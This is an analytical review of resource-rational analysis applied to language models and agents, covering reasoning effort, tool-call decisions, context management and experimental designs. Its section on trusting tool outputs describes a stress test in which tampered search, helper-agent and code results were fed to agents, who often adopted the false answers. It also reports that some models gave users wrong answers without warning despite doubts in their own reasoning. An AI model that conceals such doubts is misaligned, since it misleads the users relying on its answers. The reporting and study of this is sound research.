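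The reasoning models oversimplified in the same ways as people did, to a degree that depended on their reasoning effort. LeGris and colleagues compare this to Simon's satisficing. The shared oversimplifications are better evidence of a similar shortcut than response times are, but a program that reproduces someone's answer may not be the rule they had in mind, and it doesn't show how they arrived at the answer.

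The match between models' effort and people's is harder to find when questions are less well defined. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, asked reasoning models to judge 121 board games, most of them newly invented variants of tic-tac-toe. The models used no more tokens on the games that differed most from ordinary tic-tac-toe. They generally used far fewer tokens judging how much fun a game would be than judging its expected result, even though "fun" is vaguer and might involve several questions. Collins and colleagues call for models that adapt their effort better. But they didn't time their human participants on the two questions, and people may well decide quickly whether a game sounds fun.

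### Switching strategies as problems grow

A resource-rational agent should change its procedure when the cheapest one changes, as people partly did in the gambling experiment. Zhimin Hu (not the Hu of the earlier studies), Roshan and Varma looked for this in *Are More Tokens Rational?* with what they call the Variable Attribution Task. It is like finding which two switches in a row control a light. The solver knows the rule, for example that the light comes on only when both switches are on, and sees the results of several trials. There are two natural strategies:

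- **Testing pairs.** Take one pair of switches, check it against every trial, and move on to the next pair if it fails.
- **Elimination.** Take one trial, cross out every pair that is inconsistent with it, and move on to the next trial.

Three switches form only three possible pairs, but 16 form 120. Across 3,000 problems, DeepSeek and Qwen models mostly tested pairs when there were few switches and moved towards elimination as the number grew. The exceptions were the exclusive-or rule, under which the light comes on when exactly one of the two switches is on, and its opposite. Under these two rules, the DeepSeek models moved less towards elimination, and the Qwen models hardly moved at all.

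Hu, Roshan and Varma argue that this exception is itself resource-rational, because a trial rules out fewer pairs under exclusive-or. But a trial doesn't always rule out fewer pairs under that rule. Suppose eight of 16 switches are on and every pair is equally likely to be the right one. The table shows how many of the 120 pairs remain possible after one trial.

| Rule | Light on | Light off | Average |
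|---|---|---|---|
| Both switches on | 28 | 92 | 77 |
| Exactly one switch on | 64 | 56 | 60 |

A trial in which the light comes on is very informative under the first rule, but the light stays off in most trials, and on average exclusive-or eliminates possibilities faster. A better argument would be that the first rule gives the solver less to remember. When the light comes on under that rule, the solver can cross out all eight switches that were off, which leaves a short list. Under exclusive-or, the solver can cross out only pairs of switches, never a single switch.

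The larger claim is that resource rationality emerges without any reward for saving computation. Two weaknesses in the evidence make this hard to accept. First, problem size predicts the choice of strategy only loosely. The best statistical model had a pseudo R-squared of 0.16, where 0 means it predicts no better than the overall frequency of each strategy and 1 means perfect prediction. Second, another language model labelled the strategy used in each answer, and it agreed with human labels on 86 of 100 answers. Random mistakes would hide part of a real pattern, which would help explain the low 0.16. But if the model mislabelled long answers more often than short ones, its mistakes could create part of the pattern, since larger problems produce longer answers.

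The third and most serious weakness is that nobody measured how much effort either strategy takes. Hu, Roshan and Varma assume that elimination is demanding because the solver has to keep many possibilities in mind. That is hard for people, but a language model can write down the remaining pairs and easily refer back to them. In the worst case, both strategies need about the same number of checks. To show that the models choose well, a researcher would have to make them solve the same problems with each strategy, count the tokens and errors, and see whether they normally pick the strategy that does better on those measures. Without that test, the models might switch strategies because people do so in the text they learned from. The instruction-tuned models switched too, which fits this explanation at least as well. Hu, Roshan and Varma acknowledge that longer reasoning could reflect a limited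 ability to keep track of intermediate results rather than a decision about resources.

Other evidence suggests that models don't always adapt so well. The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* reports an analysis of more than 170,000 reasoning traces from open models. As tasks got harder, the models relied heavily on simple default strategies.

A model can write more on harder problems without weighing effort against reward. If it reasons until it has an answer, it will write more when the answer takes more steps to reach. All of de Varda and colleagues' findings are therefore compatible with the fifth prediction, that models won't limit their thinking when it carries no penalty. A model that stopped early because finishing wasn't worth the effort would count against that prediction. Researchers could test for this by keeping a problem the same and changing only how much a correct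 answer is worth, as the bus experiments did with people, but none of these studies varied the stakes.

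## Tools and external memory in working agents

How long a model reasons matters less when it can use tools for part of the work. Many language models now work as agents: a program carries out the actions a model writes, adds the results to the model's input and runs the model again. Through these actions, the model can use tools to do things that would otherwise be impossible or take much more time or computation. A few lines of code can replace a long series of reasoning steps. Web search supplies facts that the model didn't learn in training, files hold text outside the context window, and helper agents can read several documents at once.

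People use tools for similar reasons. In *Cognitive Offloading*, Risko and Gilbert (2016) use that term for physical actions that reduce the mental demands of a task, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder. In experiments cited by *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, such aids cut memory errors by at least 90%. But setting a reminder takes time and effort, which are wasted if the person would have remembered anyway.

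Deciding well when to write something down requires an accurate idea of one's own memory. According to *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, people base this decision on how confident they are in their memory. They will tend to set too many reminders if they underrate their memory and too few if they overrate it. *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting* examines whether training can correct this.

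### When a tool call is worth making

An agent has the same decision to make about its tools. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, derive a rule for it. In simplified notation, an agent should call a tool if

$$P_{\text{tool}} - P_{\text{alone}} > \frac{c}{R}$$

Here $P_{\text{tool}}$ and $P_{\text{alone}}$ are the chances of a right answer with and without the tool, $c$ is the extra cost of the call and $R$ is what a right answer is worth.

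Suppose the tool gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time, a right answer is worth 1 point and each call deducts 0.05. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time alone should call the tool, because the expected gain of 0.09 exceeds the deduction. A model that is right 96 per cent of the time would gain only 0.03, so it should answer by itself. Calling is worthwhile only for models that are right less than 94 per cent of the time. Without the deduction, this threshold rises to 99 per cent. Zeng and colleagues therefore describe overuse as rational for a model that is not penalised for its calls.

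The rule only works if the model can estimate its own accuracy on each question. Suppose a model is always right on half of its questions and right 80 per cent of the time on the rest. Without the tool it averages 0.90. If it can estimate only its average accuracy, it will call the tool every time and score 0.94 after a deduction for the calls. If it can distinguish the two kinds of question, it will call the tool only on the hard ones and score 0.97 after the deduction.

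A tool call often costs much less money than a mistake. Zellinger and Thomson estimate from data on malpractice suits that a wrong medical diagnosis costs about $333 on average. At that price, a one-cent search is worth making if it raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by just 0.003 percentage points. In such a case, the price of the search hardly matters compared with the delay and the chance that the tool will make the answer worse.

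### Wasted calls and missed calls

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured how well models make this decision. In one task, models described 500 people, places and other things from real chat logs, and another model scored their factual accuracy from 0 to 1. Each model did the task without web search, with search required, and with search optional. The last column shows the score from picking the better of the no-search and required-search results for each item. Percentages show how often the model searched.

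| Model | No search | Always search | Free choice | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so neither model's choice depended on the question. GPT-5.5 searched nearly as often as the hindsight policy but gained nothing from it, which suggests that it searched on the wrong questions. How much it could have gained is unclear, because the hindsight column takes the higher of two noisy scores for each question and would be above 0.86 even if searching made no real difference.

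Zeng and colleagues found similarly indiscriminate tool use in school mathematics, where the tool was a Python interpreter. They divided the problems by whether a model usually solved them unaided. Gemini 3 made 0.86 calls per problem on those it could solve and 0.88 on those it couldn't. With the tool available, its accuracy on the easy problems fell from 98.0 to 86.5 per cent. Some of that fall is an artefact, because they used the same attempts to classify problems as easy and to measure accuracy without the tool, but the fall is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

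Asking a model to make fewer tool calls doesn't fix the problem. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 18 kinds of task, each with easy versions that most models can do without tools and hard versions that almost none can. By default, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. When Sun and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to use tools sparingly because they were expensive, it skipped necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones. For each call saved per task, its accuracy fell by 17.3 percentage points on easy tasks and 42.4 on hard ones.

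Yet a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity before the model began to answer could predict quite well whether it would need a tool. Using that prediction to write the first sentence of the model's response cut tool calls by 38 per cent, with an accuracy loss of only 1.7 per cent. Sun and colleagues conclude that models already know when they need tools and fail to act on it. This may overstate what the models know. The questions for many of the hard tasks contain enormous numbers or invented names, so the classifier could be detecting signs of difficulty that the model has never connected with its own chance of success.

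Models also fail to call tools when they need them. Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Translate-R1*, cite a 2025 study in which language models never used the translation tools they had, in any of 14 languages, although translating would have helped a great deal. Even when a model makes the right call, it may ignore the result. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined four models on four sets of problems, and in every combination at least 15 per cent of the errors came from ignoring a correct tool result.

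### Charging for calls

Zeng and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-weight model only for correct answers, which raised its calls from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. They then continued training with a penalty of 0.05 for each call the model made in reaching a correct answer. The table compares this with training without a penalty. AIME is a difficult competition for school students.

| Test | 7B, no charge | 7B, charge | 32B, no charge | 32B, charge |
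|---|---|---|---|---|
| School problems | 2.2 calls, 92.3% right | 0.3 calls, 92.4% | 0.5 calls, 94.1% | 0.1 calls, 94.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 4.5 calls, 40.0% | 2.3 calls, 35.8% | 3.2 calls, 56.9% | 1.5 calls, 59.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.6 calls, 23.3% | 2.5 calls, 24.2% | 4.1 calls, 54.7% | 1.7 calls, 53.3% |

Both models cut at least 80 per cent of their tool calls on the school problems and between 49 and 71 per cent on the competition problems. This fits the fifth prediction, which implies that a model penalised for tool calls should cut them most where the tool helps least. The evidence is stronger than that from the penalty on reasoning tokens, under which the larger model cut tokens equally on easy and hard questions. Accuracy barely changed overall. The smaller model's drop on AIME 2024 may be due to chance, because each AIME set has only 30 problems.

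A penalty on tool calls can also discourage a model from using a tool it needs. Jayarao and colleagues gave a small model a translator and trained it on questions in 22 languages. With no penalty, the model translated almost everything, often twice, including questions in languages it already handled well. A fixed penalty for each call stopped the unnecessary translations but also the necessary ones. On factual questions in less common languages, the model scored 48.7 with the fixed penalty and 74.5 when the penalty applied only to questions it had repeatedly answered correctly without the translator. With this conditional penalty, the model earned as much reward as it did with no penalty, at 66 per cent of the cost.

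The failure of the fixed charge is awkward for the framework. According to the tool-call rule, a fixed charge should be enough, because a model should still make any call whose gain exceeds the charge. A gain of about 26 points should justify all but a very high charge, yet Jayarao and colleagues got much the same result at every level they tried. Training evidently failed to find the policy that maximized its reward. Their explanation, which applies to all the unconditional charges they tested, is that a model sometimes guesses correctly in a language it can't read. Those lucky answers make the translator look unnecessary, so the model uses it less and has fewer chances to learn how much it helps.

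In *Act Wisely*, Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) avoid a similar problem in a model that answers questions about images. If one score combines accuracy with low tool use, a wrong answer that used no tools can be rated as highly as a right answer that used several. Yan, Tong and colleagues therefore compared the number of tool calls only among correct answers. The model's tool use fell from 98 to 2 per cent while its accuracy rose, so nearly all the calls had been unnecessary on those tests.

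### Context and notes

A long context window can serve as a large working memory, but a model can't use all of it equally well. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (*Context Rot*, 2025) found that 18 models became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. The weakness now depends more on the task. Yen, Mani and colleagues (*LEAPS*, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens. The leading models were nearly perfect at finding a stated fact but did much worse at tracking a long series of changes, such as which cup hides a ball after many swaps. At 512,000 tokens, models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 often did no better on such tasks than naive strategies like guessing.

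The position of evidence in the input also affects how much systems use it. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that three systems, including Jev, made least use of evidence in the middle, even when inputs were only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens long. On Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, a test using long, fragmented medical records, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, has a pass rate of 43.9 per cent. Those cases are difficult for other reasons too, so length may not be the main obstacle.

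A long context also costs more than the price per token suggests, because an agent pays for it again at every step. The research group Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Opus 5, for which reusing stored text costs $0.50 per million tokens. At that price, a history of 100,000 tokens adds 5 cents to each step, or $5 over 100 steps, and a history of 900,000 tokens adds 45 cents, or $45 over 100 steps. New text also takes time to process. By Epoch AI's fitted curve, GPT-6 Astra takes about 3.6 seconds to begin answering with an input of 100,000 tokens, and about 27 seconds with 850,000.

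The default context limits of two widely used coding agents fit their developers' prices. OpenAI doubles the input price of its GPT-5.6 models when a request exceeds 272,000 tokens, and its agent, Codex, by default replaces its history with a summary before reaching that length. Anthropic charges the same price per token at any length, and its agent, Claude Code, allows a million tokens by default. However, developers chose these defaults, not the models, and OpenAI has also said that it wants to keep Codex's context free of clutter.

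Summarising discards information, so it is a heuristic, and it seems to be a good one. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that kept their full history with agents that wrote a summary after every action and restarted from that summary. The agents were tested on repairing real software and completing command-line tasks.

| Model and test | Accuracy, full history | Accuracy, summary each time | Longest context (tokens), full history | Longest context, summary each time |
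|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, software | 70.0% | 70.2% | 200,000 | 16,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, command line | 47.2% | 51.8% | 130,000 | 19,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, software | 84.4% | 82.4% | 173,000 | 15,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, command line | 87.6% | 84.3% | 133,000 | 37,000 |

They also put long documents in files and let the agents read the parts they needed. Across seven tests, this did at least as well as giving the model everything at once, except for one drop of 0.4 points, and sometimes much better. The amount an agent read generally didn't grow in proportion to the document's length.

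The first prediction was that models would discard less because holding text in context uses few resources. These agents instead discard nearly everything and work from notes, as people do. The prediction's assumption is roughly true when a model gives a single answer, but false when a task takes hundreds of steps. Some tasks do need the details, and Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that watches a long series of coin tosses and later has to report one of them. An agent that keeps a complete record in a file can still report that toss after a summary would eventually have lost it.

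### Trusting what comes back

An agent that hands over part of a task must then decide whether to believe the result. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), Yang, Song and colleagues secretly altered what tools returned to 14 models. Search results contained a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. Summaries from a helper agent contained a false claim, and code returned a wrong number. The last column counts only questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool.

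| Tool | Wrong result adopted | Adopted over a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Helper agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, adopted the plausible wrong answer from search about half the time.

Much of this could be good policy in an ordinary environment. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time and its tool is right 99 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the tool is right more than nine times in ten. An agent that always accepts the tool's answer will do well in normal use but fail every time in an experiment where somebody has tampered with the tool.

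That defence doesn't cover every case. In more than a tenth of runs, agents adopted search results in which the wrong answer was unrelated to the question, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor. In some cases, a model's written reasoning included doubts about the result and even the correct answer, but the model gave the user the wrong answer without a warning. Models also accepted the same wrong numbers much more often from code output than from the user. They seem to follow a rule of trusting certain sources without checking whether the content makes sense. Instructions to verify results reduced the problem for all three tools.

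Agents may trust search more than they should because it rarely fails visibly. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) points out that faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something. It argues that agents are overconfident after searching because they treat the search itself as due diligence. Whether searching helps also depends on the subject. In *TimeSeek* (2026), it helped forecasting agents with economics and sport but was often useless or harmful in politics and science.

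None of this shows that agents favour the first search result over later ones. Yang and colleagues assigned each question a single wrong answer, so an agent that searched again would probably have found the same answer. Testing for that preference would require a list of results in which the first is wrong and the others are right.

A note can also be accurate when an agent writes it and wrong by the time the agent needs it. People are poor at catching errors in their own notes. In *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, participants rarely noticed when experimenters had altered their stored information, and they often came to remember the inserted information as real. The tool-call rule also covers rechecking. If checking reduces utility by 0.05, a note that is 97 per cent likely to be right isn't worth rechecking, but one that is 90 per cent likely to be right is.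 An experimenter could vary how often files change after an agent takes notes on them and see whether the agent rechecks more when the files change more often.

### Interfaces built for people

Tools remove some of an agent's reasons to use human shortcuts. An agent that can run code doesn't need to estimate a sum or guess a carry. A short program can also track the cups through any number of swaps, though Yen and colleagues had told their models not to use code. An agent with a good search tool has less reason to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

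But many agents also work with websites and programs designed for people, which slow them in some of the ways they slow people. A screen shows a few items at a time, and the next page appears only after a click. Parallel computation helps little, because each step has to wait for the one before. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, at roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent at roughly 75 minutes. At that speed, looking at one more option takes appreciable time.

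The stronger effect probably depends on how the agent gets its information. Suppose an agent is buying a printer from a shop that sells 500 models. With direct access to the shop's database, it can compare all of them in one query, so it has no reason to satisfice. If it has to click through 25 pages of 20 printers, its best policy may be to take the first one that is good enough, as it often is for a person. Researchers could give the same agent both versions of the task. If it stopped early only on the website, the interface would be the likely cause. If it also settled for the first acceptable printer in the database, a habit learned from human text would be a better explanation.

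## Whether the predictions are easier to test on AI systems than on brains

The most serious objection to resource-rational analysis is that a researcher could use it to make almost any behaviour look optimal, because the researcher chooses the utilities, the environment and how heavily to penalise effort, and can revise them when a prediction fails. For example, the researcher can say that an agent bought the first acceptable printer it found because opening another page would have taken too much effort, or that it read all 25 pages because a better printer was worth the effort.

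### Fitting the costs to the behaviour

Suppose again that an agent takes a majority vote among its own guesses, that each guess is right with probability 0.7, and that a correct answer is worth 1. If each guess deducts a fixed amount from the reward, one guess is best when the deduction is above 0.042, three when it is between 0.026 and 0.042, and five when it is between 0.019 and 0.026. Every odd number of guesses is best for some deduction, so taking five doesn't show that an agent is resource-rational.

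The theory becomes testable when researchers change the penalty for each guess by a known amount. If five guesses were best before, halving the penalty makes nine or eleven best, whatever the original penalty was. An agent that still made five guesses, or jumped to 25, would count against the theory.

In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs objected that the method does not restrict what counts as a limited resource. Researchers explain decisions by limited time, recall by limited memory, and reasoning by the number of variables a person can handle. Bates and his co-authors warned that this could lead to "just-so" theorizing, and preferred a single limit on how much information the mind can carry. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) replied in *Advancing rational analysis to the algorithmic level* that time and memory are different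 resources, and that researchers should base each assumed limit on evidence or test it.

Researchers should measure the costs of computation independently of the behaviour they want to explain, but Lieder and Griffiths admit that the costs often have to be estimated by fitting a model to behaviour, as they did for the steps in the anchoring model. They recommend then judging the model by how well it predicts results it wasn't built to explain.

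The choice of environment gives the researcher still more freedom. Two other commentators, Davis and Marcus, pointed to failures of human memory. Lieder and Griffiths replied that memory may be adapted to the conditions in which people evolved, when memorising ten-digit numbers was unimportant. This may well be true, but nobody can observe those conditions to check. A network's environment is its training data, which a researcher can examine or even create.

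### A method or a claim about minds

The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev, in another of the commentaries, accused Lieder and Griffiths of confusing a method with a claim. They presented resource-rational analysis as a way to generate hypotheses, but they also wrote that people's decision mechanisms seem "surprisingly resource-rational". Rahnev argued that the method can't support that claim, because for most experimental tasks it isn't hard to find assumptions that make behaviour look nearly rational. Calculating the best strategy would also require a description of every environment a person and their ancestors had lived in. Anyone who claims that people are rational should therefore use a model with no adjustable numbers, fixed before seeing the data.

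Lieder and Griffiths accepted most of this. They replied that assuming optimality helps researchers search through the endless possible mechanisms, and that the assumption's successes show only that it is useful. They also thought it plausible that researchers leave unsuccessful analyses unpublished, although they had seen no evidence of it.

This reply defends only the method. The six predictions about what AI systems do would still be wrong if the systems did something else.

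### The difficulty of finding the best procedure

Lieder and Griffiths rely on evolution, development and learning to supply people with good heuristics. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, asked how hard it would be to find such heuristics. They imagined a list of the situations a creature may face, with what it perceives in each, the available actions and how good each action would be, plus a set of possible procedures and the resources each requires. The task is to find a procedure that does well enough across all the situations without using too many resources.

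Rich and colleagues proved that the search for a good procedure is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving every case would also solve a large family of notoriously difficult problems. They did this by translating a known hard problem into the search, which shows that the search can't be fundamentally easier than that problem. Similarly, if someone could easily turn any scheduling problem into a map-colouring puzzle and read the schedule off the coloured map, then colouring maps couldn't be fundamentally easier than scheduling.

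Finding a procedure remains hard even when it only has to be good enough, and even when the search is random, so the result also covers mutation and selection. It applies to Gigerenzer's adaptive toolbox too. The classical chooser who maximises expected utility would be easy to evolve, because a short program that tries everything is enough, but that program would take impossibly long to run. Rich and colleagues conclude that theories of heuristics that need little computation move the hard work from thinking to evolution without explaining how evolution does it.

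The proof is about the hardest cases. Rich and colleagues suggest that the real world may be "friendly", tending to present problems that minds and evolution can solve. So evolution may have found good heuristics anyway, but a theorist who claims this still has to explain how.

The same reasoning should apply to the training of neural networks. Training is also a search with limited computation and some randomness, so it isn't guaranteed to find the best program for every task and every machine. In practice, Jayarao and colleagues' model stopped using a translator that it needed, although using it would have earned more reward. Researchers can measure this kind of shortfall in a network by building a better procedure by hand, putting it into an identical network and comparing the scores, which nobody can do with a brain.

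### What researchers can control

Researchers can also count a network's operations, change its hardware or training, run it again and alter its internal activity. Best of all, they know what its training rewarded. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, used this to test two economic theories of human learning on an image network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. They trained it with three versions of this penalty:

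$$L_\beta = -\beta\, y \log a - (1-\beta)(1-y)\log(1-a)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the X-ray is labelled as showing pneumonia and 0 if it isn't, $a$ is the network's confidence that the X-ray shows pneumonia, and $\beta$ is the weight on pneumonia cases, which made up only 1.3 per cent of the images. The researchers ran the training 400 times for each of three weights, which took about 1,800 hours of computing in total. The equivalent experiment on people would be impossible, because it would require raising 1,200 of them under three systems of reward.

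According to the first theory, the network ends up with the best of a fixed set of things it can learn. Training with a given weight should then produce the lowest penalty at that weight. The table shows average penalties, multiplied by 100 and corrected for how each weight distorts the confidence scores.

| Weight used for scoring | Trained with 0.7 | Trained with 0.9 | Trained with 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
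| 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

Training with 0.7 gave the best results in every row. The differences were below half a per cent but reliable enough to reject the theory (p = 0.001).

The second theory, costly learning, allows some things to be harder to learn than others, so a network may pass over a better option because it is too hard to learn. The theory fails if reassigning the trained networks among the three weights lowers the total penalty, because no set of learning costs could explain that. Caplin and colleagues found no such reassignment, but the margin was small. Exchanging the networks trained with weights of 0.7 and 0.9 raised one penalty by 2.55 units and lowered the other by 2.53, and only 53 per cent of resampled data sets met the condition exactly. The theory therefore passed the test but gained little support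 from it. Still, the test didn't require assuming the learning costs in advance, and the first theory failed it.

The costs in this theory are "pseudo-costs", which needn't correspond to time, electricity or anything else the machine uses. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar term, "learning friction", which covers limited capacity, difficulties in training and anything else that makes informative predictions harder to obtain. Economists can use such a broad term to study how a network responds to incentives, but nobody can derive a particular heuristic from it without specifying what the cost is.

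Changing a reward can also affect how well a network learns. Autor, Caplin and Martin, in *Misaligned by Design*, point out that a classifier must both learn about its cases and decide how to label them. Adjusting the penalty to reflect human priorities can improve the incentive for labelling but weaken the incentive to learn. In their two main applications, training with a penalty that ignored those priorities and adjusting the predictions afterwards worked better. An experimenter who changes a reward or penalty should therefore check that the network still learns the task well.

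### Which cost to count

Counting operations precisely doesn't settle which of them matter. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens per second at $40 per million tokens, and reuses stored text at $0.20 per million. It could answer a question in three ways (the third also takes 12 seconds to get started):

| Procedure | New tokens | Waiting time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long chain of reasoning | 1,000 | 20 seconds | $0.040 |
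| A vote among 20 short answers written in parallel | 2,000 | 2 seconds | $0.080 |
| Finding the answer in 400,000 tokens of stored text | 50 | 13 seconds | $0.082 |

The first procedure is the cheapest, the second is the fastest, and the third uses the fewest new tokens. Counting arithmetic operations might produce a different ranking, because each new token in the third procedure has to draw on all the stored text. A researcher who picked the measure afterwards could call any of the three procedures resource-rational. The measure should be a quantity that training penalized, but training may not have penalized any of these quantities.

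Researchers may also infer a scarce resource from the errors it is supposed to explain. Emura and Sugawara conclude from their dual-task experiment that language models have something like human working memory, which arithmetic uses up. They may be right, but researchers would have to measure that resource independently of the errors before using it to explain them.

Commercial language models have further drawbacks. They learned from human text, and changing only the instruction data, as Itzhak and colleagues did, doesn't remove that text's influence. Some don't follow requested thinking budgets. A company can also change a closed model without telling anyone, so a repeated experiment may test a different system.

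### An experiment with the answer worked out beforehand

A better test would use small networks that learn one artificial task and never see human text. Suppose a network earns 1 point for choosing the correct one of two options. It can look at three independent clues, which point to the correct option 80, 70 and 70 per cent of the time. Following the best clue alone gives 80 per cent accuracy. Following the majority gives 82.6 per cent, because when the two weaker clues both disagree with the best one, they are more likely to be right.

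The researchers train networks that are identical except for what they pay. Some pay for each look at a clue. Others pay for each round of looking, but can look at all three clues in the same round. The first charge resembles the position of a person who considers things one at a time, and the second resembles that of a machine with parallel hardware. The best procedures follow by calculation:

| Charge | Best procedure | Choice when the best clue opposes the other two |
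|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per look | Look at the best clue and one other, then the third if they disagree | Goes with the two |
| 0.05 per look | Look only at the best clue | Goes with the best clue |
| 0.05 per round | Look at all three clues at once | Goes with the two |

The networks that are penalized for each look should switch procedures when the penalty reaches about 0.019 per look. Above that, the penalty for an average of 1.38 extra looks outweighs the 2.6-percentage-point gain in accuracy. The researchers would publish this threshold before training any networks.

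Researchers would need many training runs for each charge, because Li and colleagues found that the order of the training data alone can change which procedure a network learns. They should also build each of the best procedures into a network by hand, to confirm that the network can run it and that it earns more than the alternatives. They should then alter the internal activity for one clue at a time, because a network might look at all three clues but let only the best one affect its choice, which a record of its looks wouldn't reveal.

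The framework would face a serious problem if most networks penalized 0.05 per look still looked at all three clues, or if those penalized per round used only the best one. The hardware couldn't explain the failure, since the hand-built networks would have shown that it can run the better procedure. Training could reasonably explain a failure on one task. But if training missed the best procedure on many tasks, resource-rational analysis would tell us what networks should do but predict poorly what they actually do.

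### The closest existing studies

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) comes closest to this design. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks and asked why the networks adopt different strategies. In one task, a network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the colour of the next one. Training uses a fixed collection of urns. The network can memorise them all and work out which urn the balls probably came from, or it can predict from the counts of colours seen so far alone.

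Suppose the collection has two urns, one with 90 per cent red balls and the other with 10 per cent. After a single red ball, a network that has memorised the urns should give a probability of 82 per cent that the next ball is red. A network that counts colours, with the standard correction for small samples, should give 67 per cent. Counting is a heuristic that is less accurate on the training urns but is simpler and also works on new urns.

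Wurgaft and colleagues treat the choice as a trade between accuracy and complexity:

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K^{\beta}$$

A positive $\eta$ favours memorising and a negative one favours counting. $N$ is the amount of training, $\Delta L$ is the accuracy gained by memorising, and $\Delta K^{\beta}$ is the penalty for its extra complexity. The complexity of each strategy was estimated by compressing its code and data into as small a file as possible, so the estimate doesn't depend on how the networks behaved.

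With more training, the first term grows, so a network may count at first and memorise later, a switch that earlier researchers had already seen. The formula also makes a new prediction, that the time before the switch should grow faster than the number of urns. It did, although the last two switches strayed from the predicted curve. Across many versions of the urn task, the formula's forecasts had an average rank correlation of 0.97 with the networks' predictions.

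This is impressive for a formula with three adjustable numbers, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, but they also weaken it as a test of hardware limits. Wider networks memorised more, which the formula accounts for with a smaller $\beta$, but the researchers estimated $\beta$ from the networks' behaviour instead of deriving it from their width. As in Marty and colleagues' formula, the penalty depends on what a network learns, not on the steps needed to run it. Because the researchers compared only outputs, a network could match one of the strategies while working differently inside.

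Other tasks may require more than two candidate strategies. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares networks against four candidate strategies on sequences where each state depends on the previous one. During training, the networks' error levelled off near that of one strategy and then another.

Other studies include different parts of the design. De Sabbata and colleagues penalized models for using reasoning tokens, but those models had been trained on human text. Liu and colleagues trained networks without human text and let some of them write down intermediate states, but they changed the networks' attention at the same time.

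### What success with networks would leave open

Even a perfect result with networks would show only that one kind of training can find economical procedures when a researcher sets the penalties for resource use and designs the environment. It wouldn't show that brains are resource-rational, because evolution and human learning worked on different hardware, under constraints that nobody set or recorded.

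Researchers can still study people whose resources differ. In another commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article, Vikranth Bejjanki and Richard Aslin describe experiments in which six- and seven-year-olds were as good as adults at combining what they had learned with what they saw, provided the task was simple enough. In harder tasks, children fall behind, perhaps because their memory and self-control are still developing. Lieder and Griffiths also recommend measuring how fast people perform elementary mental operations. If those speeds predicted which heuristic a person would use, without any resource parameters being fitted afterwards, that would be direct evidence about brains.
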